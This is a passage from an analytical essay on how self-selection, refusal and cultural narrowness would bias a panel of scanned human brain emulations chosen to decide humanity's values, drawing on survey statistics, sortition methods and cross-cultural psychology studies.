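A correlation of 0.18 is small, but selection can magnify its effect. Suppose organisers recruited only from the tenth of the population that approved most. If approval and Machiavellianism both follow a bell curve, the average recruit would be more Machiavellian than about 62 per cent of people. That difference is modest, but members who could copy themselves and think 1,000 times faster than their constituents would have unusual opportunities to manipulate them.

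The same study found a stronger correlation, 0.26, between approval and utilitarian answers to 12 dilemmas about harming one person to save others. By the same calculation, the average recruit would be more utilitarian than about 68 per cent of people. This could affect the panel's conclusions even if every member were honest, because the panel would have to decide, among other things, whether gains to many people can outweigh one person's loss.

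*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) draws on other answers from the same 1,007 people, again in an exploratory analysis. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of uploading was 4.58 among those who thought consciousness ends with death, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. The more strongly people felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things, the less they tended to approve (a correlation of −0.19). The believers' average was close to the middle of the scale, so they were far from united against uploading.

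None of these studies asked participants whether they would upload themselves. A person can think the scientist did nothing wrong and still refuse to do the same. The story also guarantees that he wakes up, which no real volunteer could count on. Approval may reveal little about volunteering, since 48 per cent called cryopreservation exciting but only one per cent had done anything about it. Differences that look modest in an opinion survey could be much larger among the people who are actually scanned.

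### Four filters

Ordinary people might not be scanned early because they lack money, doubt that the copy would be the same person, are unwilling to take the risk, or have no social ties to the people running the project. These barriers overlap, but organisers would need a different remedy for each.

Most of the world's people could not afford even Nectome's early price of $20,000, before adding the cost of travel to Oregon. Cost also matters in rich countries. In the survey by Gillett and colleagues, 39 per cent gave expense as a reason for not having signed up, and 37 per cent said they might sign up if cryopreservation cost the same as cremation. Respondents with low incomes for their age were also less likely to want to see what the future would be like, at 37 per cent against 53 per cent of those with high incomes. Even if scans were free, the low-income group might still be less keen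 to have one.

Whether people believe the copy would be them matters most if the scan is fatal. Someone who thinks the emulation would be a different person, or that the soul goes elsewhere, has no selfish reason to die for it. The difference in approval between people who believe in an afterlife and people who don't supports this, as does the atheist majority in Marty's survey. But Gillett and colleagues expected people who don't believe in an afterlife to be more likely to want cryopreservation, and found no significant link. They had described cryopreservation to respondents as emergency medicine, which may be easier to reconcile with faith than becoming a program.

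If scanning destroyed the brain, most people who think uploading is death would refuse it, so the panel would consist largely of people who had already taken one side on what a person is. Yet the panel might have to decide whether emulations count as people, or whether humanity should become digital, and its members would hardly have the range of opinion found outside it. A harmless scan would reduce this bias, because doubters could agree to it and go on living.

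The first customers are betting on a technology that nobody has shown to work. Donnelly quotes the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who in 2015 called the revival or simulation of frozen brains "an abjectly false hope". According to the Cryonics Society, many of Marty's respondents saw cryonics as a rational wager, with a modest cost for a chance at another lifetime. Gillett and colleagues worried that even their prize draw might have attracted people inclined to gamble. None of these surveys measured willingness to take risks directly, so it is unknown how much more willing the first customers are to take risks than other people. The difference should be smaller among people who are about to die, because they have little time left to lose. Among healthy volunteers it could be large, and a panel drawn from them might accept dangers on humanity's behalf that most people would refuse, such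 as a small chance of extinction in return for a much larger future.

Social ties determine who hears of an offer and trusts the people making it. Harms, an AI alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, flew to Oregon, talked to Nectome's entire team and bought two of the $20,000 offers. A Nectome employee told readers that the company did not expect to offer the deal for long, "or much more widely than this particular community", because it wanted to be fair to early supporters who were taking a risk. This is a reasonable way for a small company to treat its backers, but it also means that the cheapest places went to people who already followed a few websites. Many of them were rationalists, members of a loose movement centred on LessWrong and interested in improving reasoning and in the risks of AI.

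### How the first entrants choose the next

Early entrants can influence who follows them without intending to take control. Nectome's buyers may transfer a preservation to anyone they like, so each person who buys two is also choosing a second candidate. Cryonics members also recruit others. When Roy advertised the survey, he offered readers help signing up and a code for half off their first year's membership of Alcor, a cryonics provider.

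Members would correct the imbalance between the sexes if they recruited their wives and sisters, but very few of Marty's respondents had persuaded a spouse or close relative to join. New members are more likely to come through friends, colleagues and online groups, where people tend to have a similar education and outlook. If newcomers recruited the same way, a group that began 85 per cent male could grow a great deal with little change in its makeup.

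Emulation would strengthen the first entrants' position. They alone would know what it was like to be an emulation, so organisers would ask them who else would cope with it. If organisers scanned a second group a month later, the first group, running at 1,000 times biological speed, would already have lived together for 83 years, long enough to develop their own customs, settle disputes and form a view of what made a good colleague. The newcomers would be joining a long-established institution as strangers. Employers who copied their most productive emulations would concentrate influence still further.

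Organisers have good reasons to pick the first subjects from a narrow group. A test subject should understand the danger and be able to describe exactly what has gone wrong, and an engineer who has followed the research for years may do both better than a randomly chosen person. Those reasons don't apply to choosing who decides humanity's values. Organisers could keep the two roles separate by barring test subjects from the panel and setting the selection rules before the first scan. They would also have to keep the whole panel switched off until its last member was ready, or the earliest members would have a head start of decades.

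### Whether the group would widen

Someone who thinks these worries are exaggerated could point to the spread of mobile phones. Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost $3,995 when it went on sale in the United States in the 1980s, and its buyers were far from a cross-section of humanity. Most adults in the world now have a mobile phone. Brain preservation might spread similarly if prices fell and people saw that it worked. There is some evidence that the public would allow this. Only 4 per cent of the Americans surveyed by Gillett and colleagues wanted cryopreservation to be illegal, although 14 per cent believed that most people did. The researchers estimated that up to 28 per cent of respondents might be open to signing up in future.

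The comparison with phones is a fair forecast of who would eventually use the technology, but it supports the panel only if organisers wait for scanning to spread. An early panel might set the terms on which everyone else lived, whereas early phone owners had no control over what later owners could say to one another. The later organisers recruited, the more people they could choose from, but the panel would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

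A public programme could widen the group sooner by paying for the scans. At Nectome's full price, preserving 200 people would cost $50 million, which many governments could afford, although scanning and running the emulations would cost far more. Even if the scans were free, people would still doubt whether the copy would be them. If the scan were fatal and the programme offered families large payments to overcome those doubts, it would recruit the people who needed the money most and pay them to die. If the scan were harmless, payment would raise no worse problem than it does in medical trials.

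The programme could also write to randomly chosen people instead of waiting for enthusiasts to apply. That would reach people with no friends in the field, including many who had never considered being scanned, but the make-up of the panel would then depend on who declined.

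## What refusals do to the sample

Suppose the organisers hold a fair lottery among the world's adults and invite the winners to be scanned. The winners are a representative group, but those who accept may be very different from those who refuse. Survey statisticians call the resulting error non-response bias and have a formula for it.

Give each person a willingness, meaning the probability that they would accept an invitation. Also give each person a score for some trait, such as 1 for people who believe in a soul and 0 for people who don't. The average score among those who accept then differs from the population's average by:

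bias = (covariance of willingness and trait) ÷ (mean willingness)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If willingness is unrelated to the trait, the covariance is zero and refusals don't bias the average, however many there are. For a given nonzero covariance, the bias is larger when fewer people are willing. The formula requires everyone to have some chance of accepting. It comes from a model that *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments* (Flores Cervantes, 2016) traces to 1988.

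### A quota for believers

In a hypothetical population, 60 per cent of people believe in a soul. One in ten believers would accept a scan, compared with four in ten non-believers. Of every 1,000 people invited, 60 believers and 160 non-believers accept, so believers make up only 27 per cent of the volunteers. The formula gives the same result. Mean willingness is 0.22 and the covariance is 0.06 − (0.22 × 0.6), or −0.072. Dividing −0.072 by 0.22 gives a shortfall of about 33 percentage points.

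A panel of 200 drawn at random from these volunteers would include about 55 believers instead of 120. Organisers could correct this by reserving 120 seats for believers, but all 120 would come from the tenth of believers who accept scanning. Suppose three-quarters of believers think that copying a mind is wrong, and only 2 per cent of them would accept scanning, compared with 34 per cent of other believers. People who think copying is wrong make up 45 per cent of the population, so a fair share would be 90 seats. They would get about 8 without the quota and 18 with it. The panel with the quota would match a census of religion, but the typical believer's view would still be largely missing.

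*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) explains why recruiting more volunteers would not help. The error in a sample's average is the product of three things: the correlation between responding and the trait being measured, a term that shrinks as the sample covers more of the population, and how much the trait varies. Random sampling keeps the correlation close to zero, and closer still in larger populations, which is why a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. But when people choose for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps the correlation close to zero.

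Using a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and telling the pollsters so. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error would be tiny for 2.3 million answers, so collecting more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

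The invented example is far worse. If organisers invited all 8.2 billion people and 22 per cent accepted, the sample of 1.8 billion volunteers would give about as accurate an estimate of the share of believers as a random sample of two people.

Meng adds that nobody can estimate the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. Pollsters learn how wrong they were when the votes come in. The panel's organisers could compare their volunteers with a separate survey, but only on the questions in that survey.

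### Who refuses, and how many

Citizens' assemblies ask randomly invited people for a few days or weekends of their time, yet most decline. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) examined 343 cases in an OECD database that had a recorded acceptance rate. The median rate was 4 per cent, nine in ten cases were below 11 per cent, and only four were above 40 per cent. Organisers count acceptances in different ways. For a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, 55 per cent of the 5,000 people contacted expressed interest, but 23 per cent agreed to enter the selection pool.

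The organisers of the Swiss Citizens' Assembly 2025 invited about 22,000 people, and 2,004 registered for 100 places, according to the University of Zurich's *Sortition*. Its companion page, *Composition*, reports that men, highly educated people and frequent voters were over-represented among those who registered. A second lottery largely corrected these imbalances and also balanced political orientation. This was possible because enough people had volunteered from every group the organisers had chosen to balance.

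UK Biobank, a database for health research, had the same problem on a much larger scale. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5 per cent took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compares these half a million volunteers with census records for people of the same ages in the same areas. Only 4.4 per cent of volunteers reported poor health, compared with 9.3 per cent in the census. Refusals also reversed some relationships between traits. Volunteers born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite.

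The researchers then gave more weight to the kinds of people who seldom volunteered, which removed 87 per cent of the bias on average across the relationships they tested. When they left the two traits in each relationship out of the weighting model, weighting removed about 69 per cent. The panel's organisers would be closer to the second case, because they could not record every conviction that might matter. A panel could not easily use weights anyway. As Spada and Peixoto point out, members of an assembly have equal votes, and weighting those votes would mean changing what people accept as a legitimate decision.

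Brain donation is more like scanning, because donors must let researchers remove and study their brains. When staff contacted American families at the time of a relative's autopsy, about 74 per cent of white families and 57 per cent of Black families agreed to donate the brain (Deep-Soboslay, Mighdoll and colleagues, 2019, *African-American and Caucasian participation in postmortem human brain donation for neuropsychiatric research*). In a survey of 1,015 people in Ghana and Nigeria, the consent rate was 19 per cent, and fewer than 10 per cent had heard of donating a brain for research (Singh, Arulogun and colleagues, 2022, *Biological sample donation and informed consent for neurobiobanking*).

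The fourfold gap in the invented example is much wider than the gap between Black and white American families, but close to the gap between American families and the West African respondents. The second comparison is loose, since the American families were responding to an actual request and the West African respondents were answering a survey.

*Organ Donation for Research Biobanking Among Historically Marginalized Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Toro, Eromosele and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies, including the African survey. Some participants wanted to keep the body intact for burial, and some worried that removing the brain would affect the soul or its passage to the afterlife. Mistrust of medicine was the leading reason people were unwilling to donate. The pattern varied among minorities, though. In one survey, Hispanic participants were more willing than white or Black participants.

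Sometimes whole peoples object. In 1991 geneticists proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project to record genetic variation around the world. A workshop the next year planned to sample 25 people from each of 400 populations, or 10,000 in all, according to *Reflections on the Human Genome Diversity Project* (Ramachandran and Rosenberg, 2026). *From biocolonialism to emancipation* recounts that the project described Indigenous peoples as "Isolates of Historical Interest" and wanted to collect their genetic information before they vanished. Indigenous leaders in Australia called it "the vampire project". According to *Inclusion of Indigenous Australians in biobanks*, their communities complained that nobody had consulted them, explained what the samples were for or settled who would own any patents.

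In 2002 the project released a collection of 1,064 cell lines. The project shrank partly because of the objections, but also because it never won significant government funding and the US genome institute developed its own project.

*Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* describes the objectors as claiming sovereignty over their genetic material. Twenty-five signed consent forms would not settle such a claim. If a people's own institutions had refused scanning, a member who accepted anyway would occupy that people's seat against its decision. A scan would also capture much more than a blood sample, including any knowledge the person had promised to keep within the community.

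### Correcting for self-selection

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually deal with refusals by setting quotas for a few traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes a method designed to give everyone in the population nearly the same chance of reaching the panel, including people in groups that have no quota, such as young women without degrees.

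The organisers send letters to people chosen at random, and those who accept form a pool. For each volunteer, the organisers estimate how likely someone with the same recorded traits was to accept. They then select volunteers with a probability inversely proportional to this estimate, so once in the pool, someone from a reluctant group is more likely to be selected.

In the invented example, 10,000 letters would produce a pool of 600 believers and 1,600 others. Each believer in the pool would have a 20 per cent chance of selection, and each of the others 5 per cent. Because 10 per cent of believers and 40 per cent of the others accept the invitation, everyone sent a letter would have the same 2 per cent chance of a seat (200 seats divided by 10,000 letters). On average the panel would have 120 believers and 80 others. A last step turns the individual chances into a lottery over whole panels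 that stay close to the quotas.

Estimating willingness is the difficult part, because organisers know nothing about the people who never replied. Flanigan and colleagues compare the pool with a general survey of the population. If graduates are much more common in the pool than in the survey, they must be more willing to take part. In their model, each person tosses one weighted coin for general reasons and another for each recorded trait, and accepts only if every coin comes up heads. A computer finds the weights that best fit the pool, the survey and the overall acceptance rate.

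They tried this on Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020. Letters to 30,000 households reached about 60,000 eligible people, and 1,715 of them (2.9 per cent) joined the pool for 110 seats. Education had the strongest estimated effect on willingness to join. In simulations, the new method gave everyone close to an equal chance of a seat, while the algorithm then in use gave some people less than half their fair chance. The researchers built the simulated population from their own estimates, so its members refused only for reasons connected with the recorded traits. The simulations therefore tested how well the method selects people, but not whether real people refuse in that way.

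Climate Assembly UK also recorded how concerned volunteers were about climate change. People who were "not at all concerned" should have had about six of the 110 seats, but the pool of volunteers contained only four of them. Flanigan and colleagues left this trait out of their main analysis and said that organisers would have needed to invite many more people to represent the group. When they included it and simulated 1,000 pools, 754 had too few unconcerned volunteers to fill six seats.

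### Where the correction fails

The method works if refusal depends only on traits that the organisers have recorded. But someone who refuses a scan because she thinks copying a mind is wrong is refusing because of a view the panel needs to represent. Statisticians call this non-ignorable non-response. The Statistics Canada page *Estimating response probabilities* describes it as the case where the variable of interest is itself a cause of the response. Most corrections assume it is absent, but Sverchkov notes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that this assumption often fails in practice.

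*Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, makes the same objection to a later algorithm by several of the same researchers. It argues that quotas can compensate for an unrepresentative pool only if, within each group, volunteering is unrelated to people's considered opinions, and it dismisses the adjustment as cosmetic. That is too strong as a general claim, since weighting removed most of the measured bias in UK Biobank. But weighting may work less well for emulation, because many people may have a moral objection to being copied, while few have one to a health check.

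Organisers could record this objection as one more trait. In the invented example, 10,000 letters would bring in 90 volunteers who think copying is wrong, and organisers would have to seat all of them to get the right number on the panel. But these 90 agreed to something they consider wrong, while 4,410 others with the same belief refused. The 90 probably hold the belief less firmly, or have some unusual reason for setting it aside. If organisers also recorded how firmly people held it, they would eventually reach a group whose members would all refuse.

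The calculation breaks down for that group because it divides by each person's willingness, and theirs is zero. No number of letters would bring one of them into the pool. Flores Cervantes recognises that surveys have such "hard core nonrespondents", although the standard model leaves them out. Flanigan and colleagues show that anyone certain to accept still gets roughly a fair chance of a seat, but concede that they can guarantee nothing to someone certain to refuse.

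### Getting refusers onto the panel

Payment would help people who can't otherwise spare the time, but it wouldn't remove a moral objection. Suppose a generous fee doubled acceptance among non-believers to 80 per cent and raised it among believers only from 10 to 12 per cent. The pool would grow, but the share of believers in it would fall from 27 to 18 per cent. According to a US National Academies report on survey non-response, extraordinary efforts to win over reluctant people may even increase the bias in some estimates.

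A harmless scan would probably do more, because it would remove the fear of death and most worries about burial. In two of the studies that Toro and colleagues reviewed, people with religious doubts about brain donation became more open to it after learning that it would barely affect the body's appearance or the funeral. Mistrust takes longer to overcome. A single group discussion with Black participants and their relatives did not increase trust in researchers, but repeated sessions with participants and their families did increase donation. Neither a harmless scan nor repeated sessions would persuade someone who objects to the copy's existence, or who doesn't want strangers to control a being with her memories.

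Compulsion could in principle remove the bias, but Spada and Peixoto cite evidence that even compulsory jury service in the United States often produces juries that are disproportionately white, older and more educated. Forcing someone to undergo a fatal scan would be killing them. A forced harmless scan would create a being that shared the original person's belief that it should never have been made, and the organisers would then expect it to work for 1,000 subjective years. If it refused to take part, they would still lack a deliberator for that seat.

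Refusers could instead send delegates who stay biological. The panel runs too fast for them to take part unless it is paused or slowed down. If delegates held seats in proportion to everyone who refused, they would have 156 of the 200 seats in the invented example, and the emulations could decide very little without them. If they represented only the refusers who think copying is wrong, they would still have about 88. It might be more practical to give a smaller group of delegates the power to block irreversible decisions.

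There is some evidence that objectors would value such delegates. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,151 people in the UK chose which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. For a general assembly, they cared most about political alignment. For an assembly on climate change, where the profiles left out party, they cared most about how concerned the member was about the climate. If people judged the panel similarly, an objector might care more about a member's attitude to scanning than about the member's age or sex.

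The post on Equality by Lot suggests keeping refusals visible. If 150 people were selected for an assembly and a third accepted, it would have 50 present members and 100 "absent members", and organisers would publish the reasons the absent members gave. Under that plan, the invented panel would have 44 emulations and 156 empty places. If irreversible decisions needed a majority of all 200 places, the panel could only advise on them.

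### Whether a refusal is a vote

Only some refusals are objections. In a 2017 study that Spada and Peixoto cite, Jacquet found six kinds of reason for declining to join a citizens' assembly, including scheduling conflicts, a dislike of public meetings, alienation from politics and a belief that the assembly would have no effect. A scheduling conflict reveals little about someone's values, but a belief that the assembly is pointless is a judgement about the institution. Someone who refuses a scan because she thinks a copy could have no soul has already answered a question that the panel might have to decide.

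Other members could argue her case, perhaps very well, and some emulations might come to believe that nobody should have made them. But the panel would include no one who had found the objection strong enough to refuse. Its votes would therefore tend to undercount people who think the objection is decisive.

People who refuse to be scanned may still accept the panel, just as people who try to get out of jury service don't necessarily oppose trial by jury, so not every refusal should count as a vote against it. Organisers could ask the people they invite whether they are willing to be scanned and, separately, whether they would accept decisions made by a panel of people who were. They could put the second question to a far larger random sample, since answering it would take a minute and require no scan. Some people still wouldn't reply, but few would have a conscientious reason not to. If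 most of those who replied said no, they would be rejecting the panel itself, and making it better balanced would not solve the problem.

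## What psychology's narrow samples show about moral diversity

A biased panel would do less harm if people everywhere had much the same values. Organisers could then recruit in a few willing countries and still expect the panel to reach roughly the same conclusions as a fair sample of humanity. Psychologists relied on a similar assumption for decades, drawing conclusions about people in general from experiments on students at their own universities.

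Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, challenged the assumption that psychology's usual subjects represent humanity. They introduced the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited Jeffrey Arnett's count of the subjects in leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. Western industrialised countries, with 12 per cent of the world's population, supplied 96 per cent of the subjects, including 68 per cent from the United States. In the leading journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. If a panel of 200 were drawn in the same proportions, 192 members would come from the West, and the other eight would each represent about 900 million people.

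Sampling has improved slowly since then. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count for 2014 to 2018 and found that 62 per cent of samples were American. Europe accounted for most of the change. Asia supplied 4 per cent of samples, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East each supplied 1 per cent or less. Another team looked at more journals over a longer period and found a slightly faster move away from American samples. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that this team only separated American from non-American samples, so its figures can't show whether poorer countries gained. Undark's *Psychology Still Skews Western and Affluent. Can It Be Fixed?* cites an analysis of the journal *Psychological Science*, which found that 94 per cent of the studies that gave participants' nationality used only WEIRD samples.

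The surveys of attitudes to uploading and cryopreservation have the same weakness. Their participants were mostly Americans, Finns or native English speakers, so we can infer little from the results about how people in Bangladesh or Ethiopia would respond to an invitation to be scanned.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player, the proposer, a sum of money, and the proposer offers a share to an anonymous responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. But in industrial societies, proposers offer about 44 per cent on average, and responders refuse offers below 20 per cent about half the time. By the mid-1990s, some researchers took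 results like these as evidence that a sense of fairness had evolved in all humans.

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the game in 15 small-scale societies, with stakes worth a day or two's wages. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the Lamelara of Indonesia. More than three-quarters of the Machiguenga offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders refused only one of 21. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, responders refused offers of more than half about as often as they refused low ones.

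The researchers traced these differences to everyday life. Machiguenga families work almost entirely on their own, whereas the Lamelara hunt whales in canoes that need crews of a dozen or more, who have to share the catch. In much of New Guinea, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, so people often refuse them. Two features of a society, how much its members gain by working together and how much they rely on markets, explained 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. A player's sex, age and relative wealth did not predict offers.

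Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that players may have interpreted the situation differently without differing deeply in their psychology. The explanation for New Guinea is similar, because someone who refuses a large gift for fear of the obligation may care about fairness as much as an American student does. If so, members of a mixed panel could discover the misunderstanding by talking, while a panel of Americans could deliberate for 1,000 years without anyone pointing out that a generous offer can look like a threat.

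### Accidents and intentions

Most Western readers would blame someone who poisons a well on purpose far more than someone who does it by mistake. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how widely people share this view. They told stories about theft, violence, poisoning and forbidden food to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale and non-Western. Each participant heard four stories. The wrongdoer acted deliberately in one, acted by accident in another, had a motive in a third and had a reason not to do it in the fourth. After each story, participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved and how the act would affect his reputation.

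Across all ten societies, intention or motive multiplied the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale by about five. The effect was largest in the two Western samples, from Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa. Intention or motive had no significant overall effect on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of southern Africa. Intention mattered little or not at all in these two societies and among the Hadza of Tanzania even when the act was poisoning a well, which participants rated the most harmful of the four acts.

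Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that people in every society consider intentions in some situations and ignore them in others. They reject the conclusion that some cultures care about intentions and others don't, although Barrett led the earlier study. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, give an example from Madagascar, where people believe that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple didn't know they were related. The same people distinguish clearly between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and on purpose.

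A panel might have to decide what a society owes for a disaster it caused by accident, and whether its descendants owe it too. Barrett and Saxe describe a search of ethnographic records in which 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of strict liability, usually for killing, under which the penalty doesn't depend on intention. Of 71 societies, 45 showed evidence of collective guilt, where a whole family or group answers for what one member did. Panel members who had only thought of guilt as individual might quickly dismiss collective guilt, though many peoples have organised justice around it.

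### Values that people share

People in all ten societies excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit a weak person in the sincere belief that toughening him up was praiseworthy. If people judge institutions the same way, a panel could not expect forgiveness for a harmful decision just because its members had sincerely come to think it was right.

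In their 2010 review, Henrich and colleagues stress that humans probably share much, including how they recognise basic emotions and the broad structure of personality. They also describe a game in which students from many countries contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. Once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and social background, students everywhere were about equally willing to punish those who contributed too little. But in about half the samples, many students also punished people who had contributed more than themselves, which American and British students rarely did.

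In Many Labs 2, laboratories in different countries repeated well-known psychology experiments and found little evidence that the results depended on culture. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* disputes the conclusion that culture matters little. The disagreement is mostly about whether psychological effects appear in different places, but a panel would also need to know how much weight people give to competing values.

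Some shared tendencies could also cause problems. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people generally condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. If people also discount wrongs that lie in the future, most panel members would tend to care too little about harm to distant generations, and recruiting from more countries would not correct this.

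### Measuring cultural distance

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, offer a way to measure how far apart two populations are. They adapted a statistic from genetics and applied it to the World Values Survey, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. For each question, the measure compares how often two people disagree when drawn from both countries pooled together with how often they disagree when drawn from the same country:

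distance = (disagreement in the pool − disagreement within a country) ÷ (disagreement in the pool)

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the countries are the same size. The distance is 0 if half the people in each country answer yes, and 1 if everyone in one country answers yes and everyone in the other answers no. If one-third of the first country and two-thirds of the second answer yes, two people from the pool disagree half the time and two people from the same country disagree four-ninths of the time, so the distance is about 0.11. Averaging over many questions gives an overall distance.

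Comparing whole distributions can reveal differences that national averages hide. On a widely used scale of individualism, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, yet Brazilians' beliefs and values vary much more than Turks' do. A small overall distance between two countries can also hide a sharp disagreement on the one question the panel has to decide.

Recruiting from only one country isn't safe even if, as a common objection to the WEIRD critique holds, people within a country often differ more than countries do. In the example with a distance of 0.11, 89 per cent of the variation is within countries, but a panel of 200 drawn at random from the first country would reject the proposal by about 133 votes to 67, and one drawn from the second would approve it by the same margin. Large differences within countries are still a reason not to trust any single member to speak for their country.

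### The Moral Machine

The largest study of moral preferences across countries is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website chose which of two groups a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They made 39.61 million decisions. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

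The researchers then compared 130 countries and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), people in the third, Southern cluster more strongly preferred to spare the young, especially compared with people in the Eastern cluster. Among the roughly 490,000 people who described themselves, differences in age, sex, education, income, politics and religion had little effect on their preferences.

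Personal traits also did not predict offers in the ultimatum game. If they don't predict answers to the panel's questions either, organisers could balance age, sex and income within a few countries and still miss moral differences they would have found by recruiting more widely.

However, the participants were not a fair sample of their countries. They had internet access and chose to visit the website, and some countries had only about 100 respondents while one had 448,125. A student in Lagos who enjoys online dilemmas may have more in common with a student in Boston than with a farmer elsewhere in Nigeria, so the study could easily understate differences between countries. The format also influenced the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appeared to want cars to treat lives unequally only because of the website's type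 of dilemma. Whoever writes the panel's questions could influence its conclusions in the same way.

### Problems with the WEIRD label

The label "WEIRD" treats Western countries as interchangeable. A researcher objects on the blog Replication Index that it makes psychology sound more diverse than it was, because France, Germany and Sweden are all WEIRD but the standard participant didn't come from any of them. The label also encourages people to treat everyone else as one group, although the Machiguenga and the Lamelara differ more from each other in the ultimatum game than either does from industrial societies. Organisers also can't assume that people outside the West are less willing to sacrifice one person to save several, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a farming population in Nicaragua.

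Education can matter as well as nationality. Henrich and colleagues cite a study in which Americans without a college education were more inclined to conform than graduates, and behaved more like East Asian participants. For some questions, organisers might add more variety by recruiting an American mechanic than another professor from abroad. But educated people still differ between countries, and academics at Kuwait University scored below typical Western adults on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning.

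### Differences that could change the outcome

A difference in values matters most for the panel if it could reverse a vote or introduce an option that nobody else would have proposed. How people weigh the present against the future may be one such difference. Henrich and colleagues report that the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, discount future rewards ten times as steeply as WEIRD people. This is only indirect evidence about long-term values, since someone who needs food today may still care deeply about descendants. Attitudes to risk may differ too. In one comparison, two industrialised groups avoided monetary gambles while two small-scale societies favoured them, but four groups are too few to establish a pattern.

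People also disagree about what makes a life good. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, argue against treating maximum happiness as a universal aim. *From happiness to meaning*, a 2026 review, finds that standard measures of well-being poorly capture ideas such as the African Ubuntu and the Latin American *buen vivir*, which tie a good life to community, nature and spirituality. A panel drawn from a narrow population could spend centuries working out how to make individuals happier without asking whether that is the right goal.

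Panel members might also fail to notice what they count as a moral reason. Kohlberg ranked reasoning from abstract principles of justice and rights at the top of his scale, above reasoning from the social order. An analysis of studies from 27 countries found this kind of reasoning in every urban Western sample and in none of the small-scale societies. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* argues that Kohlberg mistook a Western morality for a universal one, and rejects the view that other societies are less developed. Many people also give moral weight to the duties of a role, such as daughter or elder, and to keeping body and soul holy. Panel members who recognised only harm and rights as reasons could listen politely to arguments of these kinds and still give them no weight.

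Settling values by debate is itself a cultural choice. Henrich and colleagues report that Westerners tend to value analytic reasoning, which separates a thing from its context and applies rules to it, while East Asians tend to value attention to the whole situation. The panel would take people away from their families and obligations and ask them to argue about values in general, which suits analytic reasoning better. People outside the West also tend to conform more to a group's opinion, so members from some societies might give up their views during a debate without having heard a better argument.

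Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs argue in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems* that psychology's theories are WEIRD as well as its participants, so recruiting different participants won't be enough. Similarly, organisers could recruit from every continent and still impose one society's way of reasoning through the panel's rules. They could let members choose their own procedure, which might combine debate with prayer, consultation with elders or long periods of living together. But someone would still have to decide how members made that choice, and a person who believes scripture has already settled the matter may object to holding the discussion at all.

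## How many minds are enough

Even if the organisers could recruit from every country and nobody refused, they would still have to decide how many people to scan. Two hundred people chosen at random would give a rough estimate of how humanity divides on a yes-or-no question, but they would leave out most small peoples. The number of options they had to choose from would largely determine whether their decision suited everyone else.

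### What a random sample of 200 would miss

If a share p of humanity holds some view and organisers draw k members at random, the share on the panel will fall within a certain margin of p in 95 per cent of draws:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ k)

When humanity is evenly split and the panel has 200 members, the margin of error is 6.9 percentage points. As with opinion polls, the size of the population hardly affects the margin. To halve it, organisers would need four times as many members.

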